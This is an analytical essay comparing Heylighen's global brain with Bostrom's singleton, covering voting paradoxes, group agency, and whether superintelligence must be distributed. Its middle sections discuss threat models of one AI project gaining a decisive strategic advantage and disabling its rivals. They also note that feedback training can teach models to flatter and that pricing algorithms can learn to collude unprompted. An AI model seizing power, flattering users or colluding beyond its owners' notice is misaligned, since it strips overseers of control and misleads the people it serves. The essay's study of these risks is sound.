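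He also thinks central control has advantages. When control sits in a separate, visible part of a system, people can inspect and improve it. His biological example is the cell, whose instructions are concentrated in its DNA, so new designs can evolve through small changes there. He thinks a cell whose control was spread over all its molecules would be less likely to evolve into anything complex, even though it might seem more flexible. A separate controller is also easier to replace. For example, voters can dismiss a government that performs badly, but not the global market.

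These arguments also apply globally. Cheap travel and communication help crime syndicates and money launderers, and let countries compete by lowering wages and taxes. Heylighen writes that such dangers "can only be solved by the creation of global control mechanisms", including international crime-fighting agencies and rules for bank transfers. The network itself may also need a regulator. On Principia Cybernetica Web, he suggests that a supranational body representing all users could change the network's standards or build safeguards into its algorithms, and he offers the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web, as a model.

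This takes the global brain part of the way to being a singleton. A government that steers a world market has to reach as far as the market does, or firms will move to wherever the rules are weakest. A single body with that reach would have something close to the second of Bostrom's powers, control over major features of its domain, but it need not have the first, the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy. The World Wide Web Consortium, for example, cannot punish a large company or country that ignores its standards.

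A democratic world republic could still be a singleton, because voters could replace the people in office every few years but nobody could replace the republic itself. Heylighen's argument for visible, replaceable control would be a reason to prefer that kind of singleton to a dictatorship, provided the people in office could not cancel the elections.

Heylighen summarizes the superorganism's control system as having "both centralized and distributed components". This is sensible and describes most countries today, but it weakens his claim that no organization is in control of the global brain. If central institutions make some of the rules, the claim can mean only that no organization controls everything, which would also be true of a liberal world republic.

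In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt objects that superorganism theories overemphasize hierarchy and all lead towards "a singular planetary governance system". The first objection applies poorly to Heylighen, who expects hierarchies to flatten into networks in which nobody is subordinate. Ronfeldt's best evidence for the hierarchy objection comes from John Stewart, an evolutionary theorist who expects powerful management at every level. The second objection applies better to Heylighen, because he thinks rival blocs are unlikely to last. Ronfeldt instead expects five to ten AI-powered entities to coordinate without merging. He bases that number partly on an analogy with the Earth's tectonic plates, which is weak support for a political forecast.

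### Adding up opinions

To count as a singleton, a global brain with strong rules would still need to act as a single agency, and Heylighen denies that it would be an independent agent. On Principia Cybernetica Web, he calls it "not an autonomous entity" and says its goals would be humanity's. If the public wanted less pollution, the network would lead people to cleaner products. If one listener wanted early jazz and another baroque music, it would help both. If people decided to stop using it, it would cease to exist.

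The option to switch off a global brain gives people less control than it seems to. No individual can make everyone else leave, and Heylighen himself expects anyone who stays out to fall behind.

"The goals of humanity" may not form a set of instructions that anyone could follow. When people must make one decision together, combining their opinions can produce a contradiction even if each person's opinions are consistent. The two listeners don't have this problem because each can have a different recording.

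Legal scholars encountered this problem in courts with several judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kornhauser and Sager described it in 1986, though the mathematician Poisson had found a similar problem in 1837. Philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma.

Three hypothetical voters must decide whether to ban a pesticide. They all agree that a ban is right if the pesticide kills bees and farmers have a workable substitute, and wrong otherwise.

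| Voter | Does it kill bees? | Do farmers have a substitute? | Are both true, so that a ban is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three has made a mistake, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group bans the pesticide if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the ban, so whoever chooses the procedure determines the result.

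Suppose each voter is equally likely to accept or reject each premise, and that a voter's opinion on one has no bearing on the other. A group of three voters then contradicts itself in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 percent of the time. With more voters, the figure approaches 25 percent. In a large group, both premises have majority support about a quarter of the time, but only about one voter in four accepts both, so there is almost never a majority for the conclusion.

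The problem can be worse when opinion leans one way. If 60 percent of a large population accept each premise, and the two opinions are again unrelated, only 36 percent accept both, so the majority will contradict itself almost every time. The same happens whenever support for each premise lies between 50 and about 71 percent, because 0.71 squared is roughly a half. Real opinions are often related, which can make contradictions rarer, but the size of a planetary vote would not be enough to prevent them.

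A cleverer way of counting would not help either. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet four reasonable conditions at once when a group must judge two independent claims and their conjunction. The rule must work for any consistent opinions people might hold. Its verdicts must be consistent and leave no question open. It must count everyone equally. It must also decide every claim in the same way, based only on who accepts that claim.

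The proof is short for three voters. In the pesticide case, two of them believe that the pesticide kills bees, two believe that farmers have a substitute, and two deny that both claims are true. If everyone counts equally and every claim gets the same treatment, the group must accept all three of these positions or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then hold that the pesticide does not kill bees, that farmers have no substitute, and that both claims are true.

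This result applies to only part of what Heylighen proposes. The dilemma arises when the global community has to give definite answers to connected questions, as it must when it adopts binding rules. Link strengths and prices, however, vary by degree, so a network can strongly associate "pesticide" with both "harmful" and "harmless" and still be useful to its readers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority votes stay consistent when people can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of voters, the majority's opinions then match those of the person in the middle. Heylighen cannot count on this, because he wants the members of a global brain to have as many different viewpoints and strategies as possible. Diverse opinions would do no harm if people could still be lined up this way,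 but there is no reason to expect that they could.

### When a group becomes an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that suitably organized groups, such as firms, courts and states, are agents in their own right. Building on his work with Pettit, he sets three conditions for an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, much as beliefs do, and states that represent how it would like things to be, as desires or goals do. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

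Organization lets a group meet these conditions despite the discursive dilemma. The three voters could agree to vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. They would no longer treat every claim the same way, since they would infer the conclusion instead of voting on it, but their decisions would be consistent. They would ban the pesticide even though two of the three oppose a ban.

This reply supports the idea of a planetary agent but raises a problem for Heylighen's description of it. A global brain that followed the majority on every question could not be relied on to act coherently, and one with procedures to keep its decisions coherent would sometimes go against what most people wanted on a given question. Its goals might still come from humanity, but it would be more autonomous than he allows.

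The procedure also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs. Ben believes the pesticide kills bees but opposes the ban. If he votes "no" on whether it kills bees, that premise loses two to one and the ban fails. The group would then appear to believe that the pesticide does not kill bees, although two of its three members believe it does. To understand such a group, an observer would have to look at its members' tactics as well as its official views.

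List counts a group as an agent when observers need to attribute beliefs and goals to it to explain what it does. Scholars of international relations, for example, often explain the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players. A deeply divided group can still be an agent, as long as such explanations remain necessary. Not every coordinated group is an agent, though. Workers on strike and villagers who jointly provide a public good may share an intention, but the individuals remain the agents.

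The market probably fails this test. Economists can explain the price of bread through the choices of buyers and bakers, without attributing beliefs to the market. The market, which is Heylighen's main example of control without a controller, may therefore be a control system but not an agent.

A future global brain might do better, since its databases and sensors could represent the world and it could act through the people and machines connected to it. Its weak point would be goals. A network that helps each user find what that user wants is more like a library than a government, because its users' different purposes do not add up to a purpose of its own.

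Heylighen's standard is easier to meet than List's. He asks whether it is useful to model society as if it were an organism, and he admits that a weaker theory of social evolution could probably yield most of his predictions. He thinks the organism model adds detail about particular functions, such as an immune system for computer networks. That may justify the model as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that society is an agent whose behaviour can't be explained any other way.

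Bostrom's standard for agency is also looser than List's, at least where values converge. He is willing to call a population with the same values an agency, while List holds that shared intentions are not enough. A global brain could therefore count as an agency for Bostrom before it did for List, but it would still need the two powers to be a singleton.

### Where the concepts overlap

A world dictatorship and a ruling AI are singletons but not global brains, because a person or a computer is in control. The same is true of a world republic whose parliament can overrule everyone, even if citizens elect it over the internet. A web that only gives advice could be a global brain without being a singleton. The concepts overlap where people enforce shared rules on one another, the rules form a coherent policy, and nobody is strong enough to defy the rules.

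A global brain that is also a singleton is hard to achieve. Suppose the global community sets a limit on carbon dioxide and a large country refuses to comply. If the other countries do nothing, the world may still have a global brain, but it has no singleton. If they create an agency that can force any country to obey, they may get a singleton, but it no longer fits Heylighen's definition of a global brain because an organization is in control.

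The remaining possibility is that the other countries follow a common rule and each refuse to trade with the country until it gives in. A small country that depends on imports might not hold out for long, but a large one with its own food, energy and weapons could do so for years. Several large countries together could set up a rival system with its own rules.

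## Whether superhuman intelligence has to be distributed

A single company with a machine far more intelligent than any human might be able to defy the rest of the world for years, as a large country could. Such a machine could make its owner, or itself, a singleton. Heylighen argued in 2012 that nobody could build such a machine in isolation, because superhuman intelligence can emerge only from the whole network of people and computers.

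Part of his argument has held up well, since the AI models of December 2026 owe much of their ability to what millions of people have written. But a few companies own the most capable models, keep some of them private and decide what they work on, so an intelligence that grows out of the network can evidently still come under one organization's control.

### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers examined the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design another better one, until the results far exceed human intelligence. Chalmers suggested keeping the early versions inside a sealed simulated world until people understood them.

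In his reply, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen argues that intelligence needs rich interaction with the real world, so a closed system that keeps improving itself will level off. He also argues that its makers could not give it sound values, because values are too subtle to program by hand. Whatever makes a stand-alone AI smarter will, in his view, also make the network smarter, and since the network also has billions of people and their devices, it should stay ahead.

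Heylighen's argument depends mostly on the claim that the network stays ahead. If that claim is wrong, a company whose AI had good connections to the world might get ahead of everyone else, even if Heylighen is right about the rest.

### Learning from the world

Heylighen had discussed some of these ideas with Ben Goertzel in a 2011 interview published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He said that real intelligence "only emerges in constant interaction with a truly complex and dynamic environment", and that the more information a system exchanges with its surroundings, the more problems it can solve. The only practical way he saw to exchange enough information was to use everyone with a smartphone, plus sensors all over the world.

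His example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which he suspected would be of little use without a huge database compiled by people. Goertzel replied that Watson mostly looked things up, whereas a true general intelligence would use what it read in its own thinking and could come up with ideas unlike anything on the web.

Both turned out to be right. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human text. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes every parameter of such a model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". This is very close to Heylighen's view that the shared background matters more than the individual machine. But the models now also produce things nobody had written down, including proofs of major theorems.

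Mathematics is the easiest subject for a brain in a vat, because a proof-checking program can check each step without information from outside. A fungus on a maize crop is harder to study, since someone has to look at the leaves and later at the harvest. Heylighen's premise therefore holds for some subjects much more than for others. Even where it holds, a company does not have to give up control. It can get the interaction it needs from its own customers, laboratories and robots, and it can also train a model on a copy of the web and run it on computers that aren't connected to the web.

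### Whether self-improvement levels off

Heylighen argues that a process applied repeatedly to its own output can shrink or settle down as easily as it can grow explosively. His example is taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, the results are 10, 3.16, 1.78 and so on, approaching 1.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks self-improvement must run away, but how far self-improvement goes depends on the rule it follows. In the table below, *x* is the ability of one generation of machines, on a scale where a human designer's ability is 1.

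| Ability of the next generation | Start | After one step | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 100 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.78 | Approaches 1 |
| 100√*x* | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,162 | Approaches 10,000 |
| 1.5*x* | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | Grows without limit |

Under the square-root rule in the middle row, returns diminish as they do in Heylighen's example, but progress levels off only at 10,000 times the human level. A limit would reassure someone worried about a runaway machine only if it were low, and the square-root rule gives no reason to expect a low one.

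Heylighen told Goertzel that he expected growth to follow an S-curve, nearly exponential at first, then steady, then stopping. He felt that the steady phase might have begun around 2000. AI has not followed that schedule. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote only somewhat coherent text. Four years later, its successor GPT-4 scored above most people on the entrance exam for American law schools.

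This does not refute Heylighen's claim about closed systems, because an AI company is an open system. Its engineers check the work, its customers complain and its suppliers send it chips. The claim may therefore be true but rule out very little, since nobody trying to build a superintelligence has to isolate it from the outside world.

### Where the values come from

Current practice largely supports Heylighen's doubts about writing values into an AI by hand. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. People then compare some of its answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers train the original model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Some developers also write a "constitution", a set of principles that an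 AI uses to judge answers. Written rules therefore play a larger part than Heylighen expected, but they work only because the model has already learned from human text what a word like "honest" means.

Training a model on people's reactions can teach it to flatter, because users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A global brain that learned from its users would have the same problem.

The values come from many people, but the company selects them. It writes the principles, chooses who compares the answers and decides when the training is finished, so none of this requires distributed control.

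### Whether the network stays ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the main argument against Heylighen's conclusion. Bostrom thinks one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a set of reading group notes on the book, defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The project could then disable its competitors and form a singleton.

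A short lead could be enough. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI takes nine months to go from the human level to driving most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. If a rival starts six months later and develops at the same rate, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival begins to drive most of its own improvement. Six months is a realistic lead by historical standards. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and in other strategic technologies the gap was sometimes only a few months.

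Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objects in a contribution to KatjaGrace's notes that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and it generally earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He calculates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone genius taking over, but a weaker one for a large company, because a team with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase.

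Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that the leader does not have to outpace the rest of the world. In his simple model, every project can use all public discoveries plus any it has kept to itself. Suppose nine laboratories each make 10 discoveries a year and publish them all, while a tenth makes 12 and publishes none. After five years, each of the nine can use 450 discoveries. The tenth can use 510, although it made only 60 of them. If discoveries also speed up research, the gap will widen faster.

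This answers Heylighen directly. The owner of a stand-alone AI gets anything published on the network at once, but can keep the AI's own improvements from the network.

Heylighen could reply that the tenth laboratory belongs to the network too. The network is then ahead by definition, because it includes everything the laboratory has, but that lead would not stop the laboratory from taking over most of the network. If "the network" means only what everyone can use, it can fall behind the laboratory.

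He had acknowledged this difficulty in the IEET interview, where he called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain because outsiders could neither detect manipulation by companies such as Google and Amazon nor improve their algorithms. His argument that the network stays ahead holds only if that secrecy ends.

Superhuman intelligence does not have to be distributed. The leading laboratories have stronger models than they release. The released models of several laboratories are close in ability, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far apart their best private models are.

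It is also unclear how long a lead would have to last. Kokotajlo assumes that AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, so a three-year lead would equal 30 to 300 years at the old pace. He thinks that at several points in the last three centuries, a 30-year lead would have been enough for the strongest country to conquer the world. He therefore gives a single project at least a 30 percent chance of being able to take over, but admits that he is arguing by analogy.

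His analogies are with warships and aircraft, which someone had to build. At the faster pace, 30 years shrinks to between four months and three years, and a company would have to turn its discoveries into weapons or factories in that time. Christiano expects a state to seize a dominant firm's assets by force sooner than he expects the firm to seize the world's. The state would then hold the advantage instead of the company.

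### Goertzel's middle view

Goertzel accepts most of what Heylighen says about the network and still expects superintelligent machines to emerge from it. He told Heylighen that someone would create a human-level AI on a fairly small network of computers, using the internet as a background resource. Connecting such AIs to the global brain would make it much more intelligent. Eventually the AIs would dominate it, and some would then leave "the whole human domain" behind, advancing faster than people could follow. Those that stayed would advance at a pace people could follow.

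Heylighen answered that it hardly matters whether an AI runs on a few computers or across the whole internet, since nobody cares where Google keeps its machines. The difference hardly affects how well the system works, but it does affect who controls it, because the owner of the machines can change what they do or switch them off.

Goertzel's account fits the history of language models better than the other, because the web served as an incubator for the models and they learned to go beyond it in at least one field. A trained model can prove theorems without the web, but it still depends on people for electricity, replacement chips and a building with working cooling. An AI could therefore think independently long before it could run without people.

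Goertzel sees no clear reason why the AIs that left would destroy humanity. They would not automatically form a singleton either, since an AI that left to pursue its own projects might have no control over the people and machines it left behind.

Goertzel has also proposed a more central role for AI within the global brain. In theories of consciousness, a "global workspace" is a hub that broadcasts an important problem to all parts of the brain at once, and he suggested engineering an AI to do this for the planet. Heylighen doubted that the global brain would need such a bottleneck, because billions of people and computers can work on many problems in parallel. This matters to his own theory because a machine that decided which problem got the whole world's attention would have a good deal of control.

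### Collective intelligence and its owners

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, summarized in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligences because they can do things that individuals cannot. One of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which factory workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process became better at improving their own part. Weyl warned that separating AI from people makes it less useful, and also dangerous, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable.

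Bostrom would agree that intelligence can be collective. In *Superintelligence* he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times our population and the same technology. If one person in ten billion is as brilliant as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people at once, and he counts it as a superintelligence even though its people are only loosely connected. But he sets a much higher bar than Weyl does. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform everything that exists today across many general fields, so no present-day corporation qualifies. Weyl and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about what counts as superintelligence. Neither MegaEarth nor a well-run car factory shows that superhuman intelligence has to be collective.

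Evans and his co-authors come closer to claiming that superhuman intelligence has to be distributed. They call the idea of a single godlike machine "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. They also cite their own experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, and encouraging this made them more accurate. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and Evans and his co-authors report that the behavior increases when developers reward models only for getting the right answer.

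This is good evidence that a variety of viewpoints helps with reasoning, as Heylighen would expect. But the debate takes place inside a single model, so one system could contain many viewpoints and still control the outcome.

The case for many separate agents is partly economic. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think artificial general intelligence, or AGI, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which could do everything a person can. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses the trend. A coordinating agent hands out these jobs and writes the summary. Businesses have a reason to work this way because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheap specialist is often good enough.

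In 2025, they could still write that most models failed at software tasks that would take a person three hours. Single models have become much more capable since then, so the patchwork may not arrive first. The argument from cost still holds, because using a brilliant model to sort invoices may waste money.

A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival. The proposed sign is a network that routinely solves problems in many fields that none of its members can solve alone. It could develop gradually, or quite suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinating agent, and that agent's owner would have considerable power over the rest. Tomašev and his co-authors also think it conceivable that the network would need no coordinator, because agents could find and hire one another. That would be the closest thing yet to challenge propagation, with software agents in place of the farmer, the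 agronomist and the shop.

Teams of agents usually have someone in charge. In a research system that Anthropic described in 2025, for example, a lead agent plans the search, assigns parts of it to other agents and combines their findings to answer one user's question. This is distributed processing under central control, as is a large team of agents that one person directs.

Such teams may gain less from working together than a more varied network would. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the success of human organizations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialization. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but how much more they gain from one another is an open question, even when they start with different instructions. Ashby's law gives a reason to doubt that they gain much, since identical teams add no new responses. If copies do think too much alike, Heylighen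 will have a strong argument for including many kinds of people and machines, but not for distributing control, because one company could run several different models and employ specialists.

### Schneider's global brain and the megasystem problem

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "global brain" for something that a company could own. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out an argument with four premises:

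1. AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent". They are either superintelligent or, like the chatbots of the time, "savants" that far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system becomes a global brain, which spans the internet, adapts as a whole and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system by exchanging information with it in both directions.
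4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes are already true. Social media users, for example, supply data to an algorithm that shapes what they see and feel. She is less sure that any system is integrated enough to count as a global brain, but in January 2025 she expected one within five to ten years. One of her candidates is a future version of Google's services. Google's search, email, maps and documents already share data and serve the company's goals.

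The argument is plausible largely because its standards for intelligence and membership are so low. A system can count as hyperintelligent while making elementary mistakes, and a person becomes a node by scrolling through a phone. Being part of a global brain in this sense gives people no say in what it does.

Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organization controls it and "autonomous" if it sets and pursues its own goals. Heylighen's global brain has no controller, so the leashed-in kind does not meet his definition. The autonomous kind might not either, because an AI that could overrule everyone connected to it would also be a controller. Schneider criticizes earlier theorists, including Heylighen and Goertzel, as utopians who did not foresee misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles. That is a little unfair to Heylighen, who worried about speculative bubbles and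 corporate secrecy, but he did expect the network to serve its users more reliably than social media has.

Schneider's most useful contribution is what she calls the AI megasystem control problem. AI services from different companies compete, exchange data and respond to one another, and together they may form larger systems with behaviour that nobody designed. Each company tests its own product, which Schneider compares to studying a single bird to explain a flock, and no company or government has authority over the whole. Experts may not even be able to tell where a system begins and ends, because one app can feed several networks at once, some of them secret.

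As evidence, she cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage over the other team. The game has simple rules and a fixed goal, so it is weak evidence for a claim about the whole internet. Price-setting is a closer parallel. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating.

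A shop that uses such an algorithm owns it and can switch it off, but may see no reason to, since nobody told the algorithm to collude and profits are up. Owning a system is therefore not enough to control what it does together with others. The owner of a large team of agents can overrule them only if it notices in time what they are doing, which gets harder as the agents multiply and deal with other owners' agents.

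## How a global brain handles conflicting goals

A global brain has no authority to settle disputes, so its members' conflicts must either be rare or end in some other way. Heylighen is optimistic because he thinks most goals are compatible, shared rules give people more freedom than they take away, people everywhere hold the same basic values, and growing abundance leaves less to fight over. These arguments cover much ordinary disagreement, but not situations in which everyone would benefit from restraint but each person does better by leaving it to others. Someone usually has to impose a penalty in such situations. Villages have often managed this themselves, but it is much less certain that a planet could, and experiments from November 2026 give some reason to doubt that networks of AI agents would do it unaided.

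### Goals that don't collide

The simplest way to handle different goals is to serve them all. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a global brain would have enough capacity to pursue both what a majority wants and "the myriads of idiosyncratic goals" of its users.

This works for the listeners who want early jazz and baroque music, because copying a recording costs almost nothing and neither has to hear the other's choice. But if they lived on either side of a thin wall, jazz at midnight would keep the baroque lover awake. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Better recommendations would make the jazz more enjoyable without helping the neighbour.

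Externalities also escape the market's feedback loop. Suppose a factory saves 5 by dumping waste in a river, which kills fish worth 8 to the people downstream. The world is worse off by 3, but the factory's goods get cheaper and sell better. A single fisher who lost the whole 8 could offer the factory 6 to stop. If the loss is spread evenly over a thousand fishers, each loses only 0.008 and would rather free ride, leaving the others to pay.

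Even one person's goals can conflict. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen describes a shopper who cares about sustainability, safety, beauty, price and much else. The greener product may be uglier, and no formula can determine how much beauty a given amount of sustainability is worth. He thinks the brain resolves such conflicts through something like a discussion among its parts, which favour different values. A global brain may not be able to do the same on a larger scale, because the parts of one brain share a body and all starve if the shopper does, while a country that wins a dispute over a river can prosper even if its neighbour runs short of water.

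*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) goes further and treats conflicting interests as "a source of strength" if people find the right way to combine them. Its examples are groups of fish and neurons in the brain, which receive contradictory signals and still produce a coherent picture of the world.

Conflicting reports are easier to combine than conflicting demands. If ten people guess the depth of a river, averaging their guesses cancels many errors, and nobody gains by lying. But suppose two villages each need 60 units of water from a river that supplies 100, and a computer divides the water in proportion to what each village requests. Each gets 50 if both are honest, but if one requests 120, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. The other village will soon exaggerate too, and the requests will no longer reflect what either village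 needs.

### Rules that people want to follow

Heylighen uses his comparison with the traffic code to argue that shared rules give people more freedom than they take away. He is right about the rule on which side of the road to drive on, which needs little policing because a driver who breaks it is among the first to suffer. But a driver who is late for work gains a few minutes by speeding, while other people bear part of the risk, which is why governments install speed cameras. Heylighen discusses both rules in the same passage and does not consider that drivers have a reason to break the speed limit. The internet also has both kinds of rule. A computer that ignores TCP/IP cuts itself off, but someone who spreads a virus has to follow TCP/IP to do it.

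Even when everyone wants a common rule, it can be hard to agree on which one. Suppose a common standard would be worth 10 to each of two countries, but whichever one switches would lose 3. Both would rather switch than have no common standard, since 7 is better than nothing. But each would prefer the other to switch, and they may hold out for years. Heylighen acknowledges that groups resist changing rules they are used to, and he cites the countries that refused to join the euro. He expects most holdouts to give in eventually, because a standard becomes more attractive as more people use it.

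### Values that everyone shares

Heylighen thinks people agree about what rules are for, which should make disputes over the rules easier to settle. He writes that every ethical system condemns murder, theft and lying, and that people in all cultures value health, wealth, friendship, knowledge, honesty, safety, equality and freedom. In his view, a religion that forbids pork and one that forbids beef differ only over details. His evidence comes from research on which social and economic conditions are associated with life satisfaction across different groups. The resulting list looks much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He adds that evolutionary theory points to similar values, because they help people and societies to survive.

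This is decent evidence that people need similar things, but weaker evidence that they will agree. If people in rich countries are happier, that may show that people like being rich, but not that they want to share their wealth.

People who share a list of values can also disagree about how much each one counts. Heylighen's example is capital punishment, which some nations consider barbaric and others consider necessary for certain crimes. In 2026 he raised the same difficulty for AI. Nearly everyone wants an AI to avoid harm, but people disagree about whether that means refusing to help someone find marijuana, junk food or an abortion service.

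Veitas and Weinbaum are less hopeful about consensus. Some people and groups prefer exploration and growth while others prefer stability and safety, and often no single value system can accommodate both. In their view, the resilience of a global society depends on how its many worldviews interact, without any one of them having to prevail. This is a more realistic starting point, but it doesn't settle what happens when a group that wants growth plans to dam a valley where a group that wants stability lives.

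According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a worldwide channel of communication should reduce ignorance and misunderstanding between cultures. Some conflicts do start that way, but in others both sides understand each other, as when two countries claim the same oilfield.

### Having more to go round

Heylighen argues that technology will make fights over oilfields less worthwhile. He calls the trend of doing more with less "ephemeralization", a term from the American inventor Buckminster Fuller. As societies develop, people spend a smaller share of their income on food, energy and materials, and a larger share on information, education and entertainment. The internet can copy information almost without limit, and Heylighen expects such shared media to turn many rivalries into exchanges that benefit both sides.

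Cheaper food and energy probably remove some reasons to fight, but some goods stay scarce however productive the economy becomes. A country has one president, a list of search results has one top entry, and status means ranking above someone else. Heylighen himself traces human competition for wealth, power and status to an inherited instinct for dominance, which better technology would not remove.

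More resources can even intensify competition. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), Heylighen and the American psychologist Donald Campbell give the example of trees in a forest. A tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours takes some of their light, so they grow taller too. In the end, every tree has put water and nutrients into a long trunk, is more likely to blow over and gets about as much light as before. Fertilizer would not help, because the trees would use it to grow still taller trunks.

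### When each gains by defecting

Heylighen and Campbell classify interactions by what one party's gain does to everyone else.

| Type of interaction | When one party gains 3, the others together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synergetic | Gain something | The alga and the fungus that make up a lichen |
| Independent | Neither gain nor lose | Two people listening to different recordings |
| Partially competitive | Lose less than 3 | A new café that takes some of a rival's customers but brings more people to the street |
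| Competitive | Lose exactly 3 | Two heirs dividing a fixed sum |
| Super-competitive | Lose more than 3 | Trees in a forest |

They think partially competitive interactions are perhaps the most common. Heylighen's optimistic arguments work well for synergetic and independent interactions, and give some reason to expect more of both. Super-competitive interactions are harder to address, because people who pursue their own interests leave everyone worse off. The best-known example is the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals, but together they overgraze the pasture and ruin it.

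Suppose ten families share a pasture that recovers slowly. A family that holds back, by keeping some of its cows off the grass in spring, loses milk worth 4, but the grass it saves is worth 1 to every family, including itself. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. If only one family doesn't hold back, it gains 9 from the other nine families' restraint and loses nothing. If no family holds back, each gets 0.

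| Other families that hold back | Result for a family that holds back | Result if it defects | Result if it defects and pays a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Without a penalty, a family is 3 better off if it defects, whatever the others do. Its defection leaves the other nine families worse off by 9 in total, so the interaction is super-competitive. As in an arms race, every family can know this and still defect.

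A penalty above 3 reverses the incentive. With a penalty of 4, holding back is always better by 1. If the families catch only half of all defectors, the penalty has to be above 6.

Families who expect to share the pasture for a long time may not need a formal penalty. They could agree that if anyone defects, they will all permanently stop holding back. A defector would then get 9 in the first year and nothing afterwards, instead of 6 every year, so by the end of the second year it would have 9 instead of 12. But carrying out the threat ruins the pasture for everybody, and the families would have to detect defections reliably without mistaking a drought for one.

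### Who imposes the penalty

Heylighen and Campbell define social control loosely as anything that makes people act more in their group's interest than they otherwise would. Even this definition is contentious. William Powers, whose control theory Heylighen borrowed for his model of the market, denied that any control exists at the level of society, because a collective has no unified goal or perceptions of its own.

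Heylighen and Campbell review four main kinds of control: mutual monitoring, internalized restraint, law and the market. On the pasture, neighbours could shun a defector, a family could feel guilty enough to hold back, or a court could impose a fine. The families could also trade grazing permits, but first someone would have to decide how many permits to issue and keep out any cow without one.

Restraint can also spread through what Heylighen and Campbell call conformist transmission, in which people copy what most others around them do. Suppose each family in a large region looks at three others every year and does what most of them do. If 70 percent of families hold back at the start, 78 percent do so a year later, then 88 percent, then 96 percent. This happens without anyone giving an order, even though each family would gain by defecting. But conformity favors whichever behavior is already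 more common, so if only 30 percent hold back at the start, defection spreads and the figure falls to 22, 12 and then 4 percent.

Principia Cybernetica's *Human society* (1995), which draws on the same research, explains why people are harder to organize than ants. Most ants in a colony are sterile, so they don't compete to leave offspring. People do, even with those they cooperate with, and what is best for an organization constantly conflicts with what is best for its members. Loyalty to a small circle also competes with the interests of large bureaucracies. Heylighen and Campbell therefore expected the path to global integration to be long and difficult, a more cautious view than Heylighen took in most of his later writing.

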